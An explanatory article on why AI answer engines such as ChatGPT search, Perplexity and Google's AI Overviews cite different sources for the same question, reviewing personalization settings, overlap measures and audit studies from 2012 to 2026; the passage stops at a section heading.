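# Should AI Answer Engines Show Different Users Different Sources for the Same Question?

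## What is an AI answer engine, and why might two people get different sources?

An AI answer engine is a system that searches for web pages, writes an answer from them with a language model, and cites some of them. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode, and the AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its ordinary search results. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links, and the reader opens a few and compares them. An answer engine does most of that comparison and gives the reader one piece of prose with a small set of sources under it.

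Two people can ask the same AI answer engine the same question at about the same time and get answers based on different sources. This can happen because the engine used their location or past conversations, but it can also happen for reasons unrelated to either person. People disagree about whether engines should personalize sources at all, and the debate is hard to follow without knowing which steps in the process can lead to different sources.

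### From question to citation

In the basic design described in *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), an AI answer engine retrieves documents likely to contain parts of the answer, puts them into a prompt with the user's question, and has a language model write a self-contained answer with citations that link statements to sources. The main products now add an earlier step, query rewriting, in which the engine turns the question into the search queries it sends.

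In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. The sample queries cover choosing a herbicide, weeding without chemicals and preventing weeds. ChatGPT can also search in rounds. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who wants the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reviewing the results, send a narrower query about one drug candidate.

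Two users' searches can start to differ at this stage, before the engine has retrieved any pages. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the lawn question may produce a herbicide query for one person and none for a neighbour. Wording the question differently also changes the queries, as does anything the engine adds about the user. If someone once mentioned a dog that eats grass, an engine with memory could search for pet-safe weed control and skip the herbicide pages. If the engine searches in rounds, a small early difference can grow because the first results shape the later queries.

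Next, the engine retrieves sources. Google runs the queries against its index, the store of pages it has already collected from the web, while ChatGPT sometimes passes them to outside search companies. The same queries can return different results. Google says time may be one of the biggest reasons people's search results differ, because new pages constantly enter the index, which can change even between searches minutes apart. Google also runs Search from data centers around the world, and ranking improvements reach some before others. Location also affects results at this stage, and account history can too. When personalization is on, Google sometimes moves the results it expects a user to like best to the top.

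The engine then has to cut the results down to what its model will read. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), by the editor of the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, reproduces Google's account of this step. Google says its systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the query and give the model snippets from them as the basis for the overview. Any cut of this kind makes small differences in ranking matter. If the model gets ten snippets, a page that ranks tenth for one user and eleventh for another will supply a snippet for only the first user's answer.

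Answers can differ even when the prompt contains the same pages. Venkit and colleagues had 21 people with technical expertise try one of three answer engines (YouChat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity) on debate questions, such as why zoos should exist or why they should not. Nineteen of the 21 complained that the answers lacked a rounded view, and the answers often supported whichever side the question implied. One participant pointed out that the cited sources discussed both positives and negatives, but the answer had followed the question's slant. A person can therefore get a one-sided answer from balanced sources, although the study tested engines from 2025 or earlier, so the rate of complaints is weak evidence about today's products.

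The last step is citation. Google links to pages that support the model's text, and it balances their relevance and quality against source diversity and a clear layout on desktop and mobile. A phone and a laptop may therefore show different links beside much the same text. The links may also leave out pages that the model read. This matters for audits, which are studies that send controlled requests to a system from outside and compare the results, because auditors usually see the citations and have to infer what else the model read.

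### Five causes of difference

All of these partings come down to five causes, and it pays to keep them separate, because people often blame personalization for the lot.

The simplest reason is that the two people used different engines. ChatGPT and AI Mode have different models and ranking systems, and they draw on different pools of eligible pages. To be eligible for ChatGPT search, a site must allow OpenAI's crawler, while Google requires that the page be in its own index and that the site be included in its generative AI features.

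The next cause is chance. When chance alone makes two answers to an identical request differ, the difference is called run-to-run variation. Some of it comes from the model's random choice of words. Differences caused by timing and data centers can reasonably be included, since neither depends on who is asking.

Wording is a third cause. The engine treats everyone who types the same words alike, but people word questions according to what they already think. Someone who asks why zoos should not exist reveals something about their views, whether they mean to or not.

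That leaves the user's place or device, and stored facts about them. Place or device includes the city suggested by the user's internet address, the language setting, and whether the request comes from a phone. Stored facts include earlier conversations, search history and the contents of connected accounts.

Different results count as tailoring only when they come from place or device, or from stored facts, because these reflect differences in the person or the person's situation. Google defines personalization more narrowly and lists language settings and localized results among the reasons for difference "other than personalization". That definition is defensible, though a reader who gets different sources because of the city they live in may not care much about the distinction. Recent searches are a borderline case. Google uses them as context for what a person wants right now, even when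 that person has turned personalization off.

### What ChatGPT and Google do in late 2026

ChatGPT tailors its results largely by rewriting the search query. In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks for good restaurants nearby and their IP address points to San Francisco, ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco". If memory is on and the user has mentioned being vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI does not pass the user's IP address or account information to the outside search companies, but the rewritten query can include a remembered fact, such as the user being vegan.

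Memory here means facts about a user that the engine has stored from earlier conversations or connected accounts. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. It searches this material only when doing so seems likely to help. A panel below the answer may list the chat or memory that contributed. OpenAI calls this panel "Sources", the same word it uses for the web pages an answer cites, and warns that it may not show every factor. Users can avoid this personalization by starting a temporary chat and choosing the unpersonalized option.

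Google has two layers of personalization. The older one is an account-wide setting now called Personalized Recommendations. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists the data it can use: age, gender, home and work addresses, saved items, activity on Google's sites and apps, and data from linked outside services. Someone who often searches for tennis may find tennis-related results ranked higher, which changes the sources they see. AI Mode may also explain physics to them with a tennis example, which could leave the sources unchanged. A note at the bottom of the results page says whether the results are personalized and links to a version without personalization.

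The newer layer, Personal Intelligence, connects AI Mode to the contents of a user's other Google apps. It began in January 2026 with Gmail and Google Photos, for paying subscribers in the United States, and Google opened it to free American accounts in March (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In November, Google added its payments app, Wallet, and said Drive and the Gemini app would follow (Stein, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, 2026). By then, users could also connect Calendar. Google's examples are nearly all about shopping, travel and meals. Its *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes AI Mode using a flight confirmation to work out that the coat a user needs is for Chicago in March. But a user who connects Gmail and Photos lets Google use them across all its Search services, including News.

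Google is also now using pop-ups in AI Mode to urge users to turn on Personal Intelligence, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*. It plans for both AI Mode and AI Overviews to take more account of recent search activity, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*.

With Preferred Sources, by contrast, Google doesn't have to guess, because users pick publishers themselves in a settings menu. Google applies their choices to AI Mode, AI Overviews and Top Stories, its panel of news articles. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) reports that people had chosen more than 600,000 different sites by August 2026. When the feature reached AI answers, 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources* reported that a "Preferred"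 label appeared only on chosen sites that were already in the response, and that Google was working on using the choice as a ranking signal. The label doesn't change which sources appear, but a ranking signal would add chosen sites that would otherwise be left out.

What happens if a user touches no settings varies a good deal from one feature to the next:

| Information | Engine | If the user does nothing |
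|---|---|---|
| Approximate location from the internet address | ChatGPT, Google | May be in use |
| Device's own location | ChatGPT | Off |
| Language, device type, recent searches | Google | In use, even with personalization off |
| Memory | ChatGPT | Depends on plan, region and workspace; OpenAI's memory page states no general default for personal accounts |
| Personalized Recommendations | Google | Carried over from the user's earlier privacy settings |
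| Gmail, Photos, Calendar, Wallet | Google AI Mode | Off until the user connects them |
| Preferred Sources | Google | Empty until the user picks some |

Google is gradually replacing older controls, and its *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that the new Personalized Recommendations setting starts on for people who had both of the old controls on, and off for people who had turned search personalization off. Two people who have never opened the new menu may therefore have different settings.

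### Measuring the difference

Auditors often compare two lists of sources using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources the lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. It runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they contain the same sources.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Ana and Ben both ask about the weedy lawn, and each gets a list of ten pages. Five pages appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 different pages, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. (Sharing half their pages does not give 0.5, which is easy to forget when reading audits.)

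An index as low as 0.33 is not evidence of tailoring without a baseline of identical requests. Suppose Ana sends her question twice, in the same words, from the same place, at the same moment. The two lists contain 12 different pages and share eight of them, which gives an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Chance alone has lowered the index from 1 to 0.67, so tailoring can explain only the remaining gap of 0.33 between Ana's baseline and her comparison with Ben.

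Suppose instead that Ana's two lists share only five pages. Her baseline is then 0.33, the same as her overlap with Ben, so there is no sign of tailoring.

The 0.33 gap in the earlier case is an upper limit, and it is informative only if the auditor kept everything else the same. If Ben asked an hour later or phrased the question differently, some of the gap comes from timing or wording. One pair of lists is also too few. Ana's own lists might have eight pages in common on one repeat and six on the next, so the comparison needs averages over many repeats. Because Google uses recent searches as context, a second request from the same browser session is not quite identical to the first, so a careful auditor starts a new session for each request.

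The index also has limitations. It ignores order, so a page at the top of the list counts the same as one at the bottom. It falls when one list is longer, even if that list includes every page in the other. If Ana's answer cites four pages and Ben's cites those four plus six more, the index is only 4/10. Two articles from one newspaper count as different sources if the auditor compares pages, but as the same source if the auditor compares sites. The index ignores what the pages contain. If Ana got ten university gardening pages and Ben got ten others, all with the same advice about mowing height, their index would be 0.

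## How much did earlier search engines tailor results to each user?

Google introduced personalized search in 2004 and extended it to everyone in 2009, including people without Google accounts. The internet activist Eli Pariser gave the worry about personalization a name in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. A filter bubble, as he used the term, forms when personalization hides information outside people's known interests and views. Pariser feared it would leave people with "a unique universe of information for each of us".

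The early evidence was anecdotal. In a talk, Pariser showed screenshots from two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" in 2011 and received very different results. He also described a search for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution that gave some people news of the protests and others links to travel agencies. Jacob Weisberg, in an article for Slate, asked five people to run searches and found their results very similar. These examples couldn't settle much, because Pariser's friends may have searched at different hours or from different cities, and Weisberg's five people may have had similar results by chance.

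*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) splits Pariser's theory into four conditions. An engine must select results for individuals, the selections must overlap little, their content must be politically charged and one-sided, and the people who get them must rarely use other sources. An audit can test whether selections differ and, with more work, whether they lean politically, but it can't show whether people also use other sources, such as television news.

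### The first large audit

Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues probably ran the first audit of Google Search, published as *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017). They collected their data in late 2012 and early 2013, so the figures are more than a decade old.

Researchers paid 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run 80 searches each through a server the researchers controlled. For each search, the server sent the same query at the same moment from two nearly empty accounts. The difference between those two accounts' results gave the baseline, and any further difference between them and the participant's results counted as personalization. On average, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of personalization.

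Those percentages are easy to misread because the researchers compared the lists position by position. Two pages that trade places count as two differences, even though both people can see both pages. Much of the difference on Google was also mundane. Searches for shops such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalized, and participants often got different branches. "What is gluten" was among the least personalized on both engines. But Google's ten most personalized queries also included "greece" and "human rights", and Bing's included "abortion" and "tax cuts".

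Real accounts differ in age, location and search history all at once, so comparing them can't show which feature changed the results. Hannák and colleagues instead created accounts that differed in one feature at a time, with a duplicate account in each experiment as a control, and ran 120 queries a day from every account for 30 days. Only logging in and the location suggested by the IP address had a measurable effect. On Google, logging in changed the order of the results but not which pages appeared. Searching from a different US state gave an average Jaccard index (shared pages divided by all distinct pages) of 0.91. Two lists of ten that differ by one page have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, so 0.91 is equivalent to about one different page in every second list.

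The researchers found no measurable difference when they varied the browser, the operating system, or the age and gender on the account. Giving accounts search, click and browsing histories typical of people of a particular age, income, education or ethnicity made no measurable difference either. They also tried to provoke personalization by having ten accounts on each engine search for news 24 times a day, with each account always clicking on the same outlet when it appeared (Fox News, for one of them). After 30 days, the favoured outlet ranked about where it did for an account that never clicked.

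Google did use people's recent searches to tailor their results, but only for about ten minutes. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for Urban Outfitters, a clothing chain, they got shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. They warned that their method could detect personalization but not prove its absence, because they had tested a limited set of features and queries.

### Political searches

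Nobody worries about search engines showing people different shop branches, so the question became whether political results also differed. Kliman-Silver and colleagues (2015) studied the effect of location in the mobile version of Google Search. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, summarize that study as finding that location mattered for searches about local services but not for political topics.

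Krafft and colleagues tested political searches on a larger scale. In the five weeks before the German federal election of September 2017, more than 1,500 volunteers ran a browser plug-in that searched Google at fixed times for seven parties and nine leading politicians. For a politician's name, two volunteers had on average 7.2 to 8.1 links in common out of about nine. For a party's name they had fewer in common, from 4.7 for Die Linke to 7.0 for the AfD.

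Links to local party branches explained much of the gap. When the researchers removed party links that clearly named a place, the average number of unshared links fell from 3.1 to 1.0 for the Greens and from 3.6 to 1.8 for the CDU. For the CSU, it stayed above three. Krafft and colleagues call the results two people do not share the "scope for personalization". The term fits because some of these differences could be due to chance, and the plug-in sent no duplicate requests to measure how many.

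A few volunteers got lists of results that looked like almost no one else's. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that the most likely explanation was the language setting. For example, someone near Paris who searched for the AfD got French organizations with the same initials alongside the German party. Krafft and colleagues found no isolated bubbles of the kind Pariser feared, though their volunteers had chosen to take part and did not represent all German users.

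For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018), Robertson, Lazer and Wilson recruited 187 people in the United States in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. A browser extension ran political queries in two windows at once, one with the person's usual logins and history and one in private mode. People who had logged in to Google got more personalized results. Personalization also varied with the query, the date and the person's political preferences, although *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024), a paper on how voters word their searches, reports that being a Democrat or a Republican did not lead to more of it. Because both windows used the same internet address, the study could not detect the effect of location.

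Even if a search engine ranked results the same way for everyone, people might see different sources because they typed different queries. Trielli and Diakopoulos asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which five search terms they would use to look up a Senate candidate in the 2018 midterm elections. Among the 1,045 respondents who called themselves liberal or conservative, the two groups chose noticeably different kinds of terms. The researchers then ran 1,878 distinct queries from a browser with no history and found that the sources returned for the two groups were strongly correlated, which they call a mainstreaming effect. Because the browser had no history, the study measured only the effect of wording, not the effect of stored facts about the user.

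Researchers who had found little personalization on Google News reported that 49% of its recommendations went to five national outlets, including The New York Times and CNN, according to Live Science's *Google News Searches Aren't Politically Biased, but They Do Like Mainstream Media*. Users could therefore avoid a filter bubble and still see a narrow range of publishers.

### Studies that found more

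Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019), in *You can't see what you can't see*, asked 30 public officials in New Zealand to run two work-related searches each and rate the results for relevance. The researchers ran the same searches at the same time on a fresh virtual computer with no search history and on Startpage, which passes on Google's results without revealing who asked. They reached Startpage through Tor, a network that hides the user's location. Up to 20.3% of the relevant pages appeared on Startpage but not in the official's own results.

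That figure probably overstates the effect of personalization. The share of relevant pages missed was only 6% to 7% in the comparison with the fresh computer, which still revealed the country. The Startpage comparison also changed the country and the route the results took, so it's hard to say how much of the 20.3% came from what Google knew about the officials. The study also had no duplicate requests to measure chance variation. The relevance ratings were somewhat unreliable too, since officials rated the same page differently 16% to 20% of the time when it appeared in two of their lists.

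Research on browsing history gives a better reason to doubt the early null results. For *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search* (2019), Le, Maragh and colleagues trained accounts on partisan browsing before running searches. Trielli and Diakopoulos cite the study as evidence that earlier browsing can affect Google News results.

The most thorough evidence comes from *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022), which ran 150 artificial users in 25 US cities from October 2020 to February 2021. A third behaved like Democrats, a third like Republicans and a third like non-partisans. Each partisan user visited several of its favourite political sites a day and searched for partisan topics. Every day, all 150 also entered the same trending election queries.

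In Matter and colleagues' study of Google, the average Jaccard index between two users was 0.58, or roughly six shared results out of eight. Sites that a user had visited before appeared more often on that user's first page, even though none of the users had logged in to an account. Users in Democratic cities got more liberal results than users in Republican cities, mainly because Google favoured local news sites. The user's own ideology made no difference. The researchers explain that the boost for familiar sites went to popular, fairly centrist ones, while the fringe sites that marked a user as partisan almost never reached the first page. They compare this to how people once subscribed to a local newspaper or bought familiar titles at a news stand.

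### Why the studies disagree

The studies' conclusions differ more than their numbers do. Converted to a Jaccard index, the German figures are about 0.43 for a search for the CDU and about 0.78 for Angela Merkel, and the American figure of 0.58 lies between them. Krafft and colleagues were reassured by the overlap, while Matter and colleagues stressed how much the results differed. The indices are not strictly comparable, because the German team counted pages and the American team counted websites. But part of the disagreement is about whether six shared results out of eight is a lot.

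Some of the gap between the two studies comes from what each counted as a difference. Hannák and colleagues subtracted chance before reporting their 11.7%. The 0.58 from Matter and colleagues reflects chance as well as city, device and history, so their stronger evidence of tailoring is that more visits to a site made it more likely to appear.

The choice of queries also affects how much personalization a study finds. Hannák and colleagues mixed factual questions, shopping and politics, and an average over such a mix can hide how much results vary on the topics people worry about. On Google, 88% of the results for "what is" questions were identical, against 66% for gadgets, and politics was the most personalized category. Matter and colleagues used only election queries, in months when there was a great deal of election news to choose from. They suggest this is one reason they found more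 personalization than some recent studies.

The studies disagree most directly about how much the top results varied between users. Hannák and colleagues found that the first result changed least and the seventh most. Lai and Luczak-Roesch instead found that lists differed most when they gave the top results more weight. They sampled 30 people with two queries each, so the larger study by Hannák and colleagues deserves more trust here, but it is also older.

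Google may also have changed. In 2012 and 2013, Hannák and colleagues found that the news links inside Google's results were almost identical for every account. In 2020, Matter and colleagues found that the panel of top news stories differed between users about as much as the ordinary results did, and that earlier visits affected the panel even more. The later users also had months of varied browsing behind them, whereas the earlier accounts had 30 days, so the different findings could reflect a change in Google or a better test.

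### What Google showed people and what they chose

All these audits compare what a search engine shows people, but whether people read different things also depends on what they click. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) measured both for the same people in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. *Nature* published a later version in 2023.

The researchers recruited participants around the 2018 and 2020 US elections, surveyed them about their politics, and had them install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The extension saved about 105,000 result pages from 276 people in the first wave and 228,000 from 459 people in the second. The *Nature* version uses slightly smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University. The researchers called the links on those pages "exposure". They also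 recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited, whether through Google or not.

Each news site has a partisanship score from −1 to 1, based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared the site on Twitter. The partisan gap in the table is the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats. The other rows give the prevalence of news from sites that expert reviewers had rated unreliable.

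| | Shown by Google | Followed from Google | Visited overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap, 2018 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Partisan gap, 2020 | 0.037 | 0.096 | 0.134 |
| Unreliable news, 2018 | 2.05% | 2.36% | 3.03% |
| Unreliable news, 2020 | 0.72% | 2.03% | 1.86% |

Robertson and colleagues translate the gaps into familiar names. The 2020 gap in what Google showed was about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap in what people visited overall was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. Strong Republicans also visited more unreliable news than independents did, in both years, without Google having shown them more of it once the researchers allowed for demographics and queries. (The percentages for unreliable news need some care. The figure for exposure is the share of result pages with at least one unreliable site, which may not be the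 same unit as the others.)

The small gaps in exposure mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, other demographics and search queries. Strong Republicans still clicked on more right-leaning results than independents did, even after the researchers accounted for their queries. Strong Democrats differed from independents in their overall browsing but not in their clicks on search results. The participants had volunteered to be monitored, and the extension recorded only the first page of results on desktop computers.

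### Do people sort themselves?

Many readers drew a simple lesson from this work, captured in the title of Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*. *Polarisation via Search?* (Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes the fear that search engines create filter bubbles as debunked, citing studies from several countries.

The evidence that users' own choices lead them to different sources is stronger for clicks than for queries. Trielli and Diakopoulos found that liberals and conservatives worded their searches differently but still got much the same sources. Robertson and colleagues found that queries helped explain differences in the results people saw, but those differences were small. People's sources diverged mostly later, when they picked a result or went straight to a site they knew.

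The ranking may still have been important, because people choose from what an engine shows them. The top three results get more than half of all clicks, according to research that Robertson and colleagues cite in their 2018 audit. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports that ranking outweighed familiarity when people selected news, and that news sites drew a more politically mixed audience through Google than through browsing without it. So the ranking may have had a large effect that mostly pushed people towards the same sources. People's choices can also affect the ranking, since Matter and colleagues found that visiting a site made Google more likely to show it.

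Robertson and colleagues measured the average partisan leaning of what people saw, not whether they saw the same things. Two people could each get ten centrist articles with none in common, and the partisan gap between them would be zero. Their study is good evidence against partisan bubbles on Google, but the overlap figures from Germany and from the artificial users are more relevant to whether people saw the same sources.

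### From ten links to one answer

Some of these findings should carry over to answer engines. Google's AI features draw on the same index as its ordinary search, so location and language probably still matter, and results for factual questions probably still vary less than results for political ones. Researchers can also reuse the earlier methods, especially sending duplicate requests at the same moment.

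The distinction between exposure and choice applies less well to answer engines. A strong partisan who clicked only on a favourite outlet in 2020 still had the other headlines on the screen. An answer engine reads the pages and writes one account of them, so it makes some of the choices that Robertson and colleagues attributed to users. A reader can still open the citations, but any tailoring has already shaped the text.

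Google had long answered some queries directly in boxes at the top of the results page. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson describe an earlier audit which found that these boxes reduced visits to the sites below them, notably Wikipedia, and made people more likely to credit Google for the information. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that the short extracts under ordinary links generally amplified partisanship compared with the pages they came from.

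Each difference also matters more in a shorter list. If one of the four pages cited in an answer is replaced, a quarter of the visible evidence changes. The two versions then share three of five distinct pages, a Jaccard index of 0.6, compared with 0.82 when one page in a list of ten is replaced.

It is less clear whether tailoring would reach those few citations. If an engine took only the top three or four results of a single search, it would be using the results that Hannák and colleagues found varied least between users. But engines now often rewrite one question into several searches, and a page that ranks seventh for the user's own words may rank first for one of the rewritten versions.

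Earlier findings that personal traits had no effect on search results are the least safe to apply to AI answer engines. In 2012, a search engine had to infer a person's interests from clicks before it could adjust rankings to match them. Hannák and colleagues clicked on Fox News for a month without causing such an adjustment. An answer engine with memory can add a remembered fact directly to the search query, as ChatGPT does in OpenAI's example of a vegan user looking for restaurants.

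## How much do sources vary when the engine knows nothing about the user?

AI answer engines give people different pages for the same question even when they are logged out and have no history. Any effect of memory comes on top of these differences, which several audits have measured since late 2025.

### Different engines, different pages

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared three Google products by sending them 11,500 queries in December 2025. The products were ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model that they allowed to search Google. Nearly half the queries came from a collection of real searches. The rest included shopping queries, debate questions and requests for local services. For Google Search and AI Overviews, an automated service imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey.

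All three products gave sources for 7,439 of the queries. For these, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index for each pair of products.

| Pair | All queries | Debate questions | Product searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

An index of 0.18 means two lists of ten share about three pages, and 0.11 means about two. Each product returned roughly nine pages, so list length doesn't explain the gaps. The two AI products overlapped least, although Google builds both on Gemini models. One reason is that publishers can keep their pages out of Gemini's answers with an opt-out that doesn't cover AI Overviews. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, and all 21 had opted out.

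*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared five systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google, a thousand on each of 11 topics. The systems were ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. The 100 websites that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the top 100 for ordinary search. The top 100 for GPT-4o-mini with search overlapped with each of those lists by only about a quarter.

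The 68% and the 0.18 that Grossman and colleagues found for the same two products can both be right, because Huang and colleagues counted websites across thousands of questions, while Grossman and colleagues counted pages for one question at a time. Two engines can both rely on Wikipedia overall and still pick different pages for a given question.

The engines also favoured different kinds of site. GPT-4o-mini took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10% for the two Google systems. It took almost none from social media and forums. AI Overviews cited forums such as Reddit, but their text drew much less on those pages than on the other sources they cited.

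Huang and colleagues also counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Compared with GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, these were 40% rarer in its answers with search and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. Words of certainty also became rarer, but by less, so the balance shifted towards confidence. The 40% figure is more informative because it compares a model with itself, while AI Overviews run on a different model and use much shorter sentences. Neither figure shows that the answers were more confident than the pages they cited, since the researchers used a model's answers without search as the baseline.

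Huang and colleagues use "answer bubble" to mean differences between systems, unlike Pariser's "filter bubble", and state that they did not directly measure personalization or ideological skew. Another limit is that they reached GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's developer interface, which can behave quite differently from ChatGPT. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of questions about mental health, ChatGPT cited 641 websites in English, while gpt-5.4-mini, reached through the developer interface, cited 21.

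The most recent evidence is from the November 2026 US midterms. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the last 18 days of the campaign. They recorded what the models searched for, read and cited in more than 15,750 answers. In most pairings, two models that answered an identical question on a given day had less than a tenth of their sources in common.

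The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions, while Grok searched for a mix of candidates, issues and voting instructions. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either and relied mostly on news, Wikipedia and polls. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok.

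Some differences between engines are related to who owns them. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 24.4% of the citations in Wenxin, the answer engine of the Chinese company Baidu, went to Baidu's own sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received on other engines.

Switching off personalization does not remove these gaps. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran almost 56,000 queries on six AI engines, using private browser windows and turning off ChatGPT's memory. Of all the websites that came up, 37% appeared in the AI engines but not in Google's or Bing's ordinary results.

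### Asking the same engine twice

To see how much chance contributes, Grossman and colleagues sampled 100 of their queries and sent each one twice simultaneously, with the same device and location. Two later audits used more repetitions. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, sent 32 Swiss-German questions about phone contracts, property, sports goods and electronics up to ten times each. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 questions to three engines without logging in, 50 times each from Germany and 50 times each from the United States, and collected 60,000 answers. The table gives the average Jaccard index between two identical requests.

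| Engine | Grossman and colleagues | Schulte and colleagues | Busch-Geertsema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google Search | 0.78 | | |
| AI Overviews | 0.66 | | |
| Google AI Mode | | 0.32 | |
| Gemini | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | | 0.28 | 0.85 |

For lists of ten, 0.78 means nearly nine pages match, and 0.46 means about six. The audits' results are fairly close for Gemini but far apart for Perplexity. Their methods differ in ways that could affect the results. Schulte and colleagues compared requests up to a day apart and left out answers with no citations, which removed more than half of ChatGPT's answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues usually finished all 50 requests within minutes, and they counted websites rather than pages. I would not quote any single number in the table as an engine's overall stability.

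Changes on the web explain little of this variation. Schulte and colleagues also tracked the same questions daily for about six weeks, and the sources overlapped about as much from one day to the next (0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic) as within a day (0.32 to 0.43). In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sampled engines every ten minutes and found that the cited pages had mostly not changed, so the variation came from the engines.

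Query rewriting is the most likely cause of this variation. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), engines write new sub-queries each time they answer a question. An audit by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues fits this explanation. Perplexity's sources varied least, and it sent the same single query every time for 298 of 400 combinations of question and country. ChatGPT did so for only two.

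*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) audited Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature, with 10,000 queries written from real posts in 20 advice communities. The audit ran the full set three times, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, two runs of the same question drew on exactly the same posts 42% of the time. When the posts differed, they usually differed a lot, with a median index of 0.26. For questions from small communities, only 25% of pairs matched exactly.

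### Device and wording

Grossman and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. Moving the simulated user from Newark to Austin, Texas, lowered the index by only 0.02. Switching from phone to desktop lowered it more, from 0.66 to 0.55 for AI Overviews and from 0.78 to 0.69 for ordinary search. AI Overviews included more sources on phones than on desktops (10.4 against 9.4 on average), although the researchers had expected fewer on the smaller screen.

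To test the effect of wording, they made trivial edits to 200 queries: changing "what is" to "what's", swapping "United States" for "U.S.", or adding or removing a question mark. They measured the results with rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. For AI Overviews, overlap fell from 0.69 between identical queries to 0.49 between edited ones, and for ordinary search it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Gemini's overlap barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.50, but its sources already varied so much between identical queries that an edit could add little variation.

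### Do different pages produce different answers?

The audits appear to conflict on whether answers differ more when their sources differ more. Grossman and colleagues found that edits that changed the sources more also changed the wording of the answer more, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same question and found that those sharing more websites were only slightly more alike, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

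The two teams probably measured different things. Grossman and colleagues compared different questions, and a simple question may have both stable sources and a stable answer without one causing the other. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues held the question fixed, which better tests whether changing the sources changes the answer. However, they looked only at which items an answer listed and in what order, and they could not see every page the engine had read.

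In Reddit Answers, the sources clearly affected the wording. When two runs for large communities drew on identical posts, 90% of the answers were nearly identical. When the posts differed, only one pair in 8,657 was. But two answers to the same question usually meant much the same thing. For large communities, the median similarity in meaning across all pairs of runs, whether or not the posts matched, was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers to different questions from the same community scored 0.33. For small communities, where three quarters of the pairs drew on different posts, the median was 0.89.

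### Why chance does not sort people by belief

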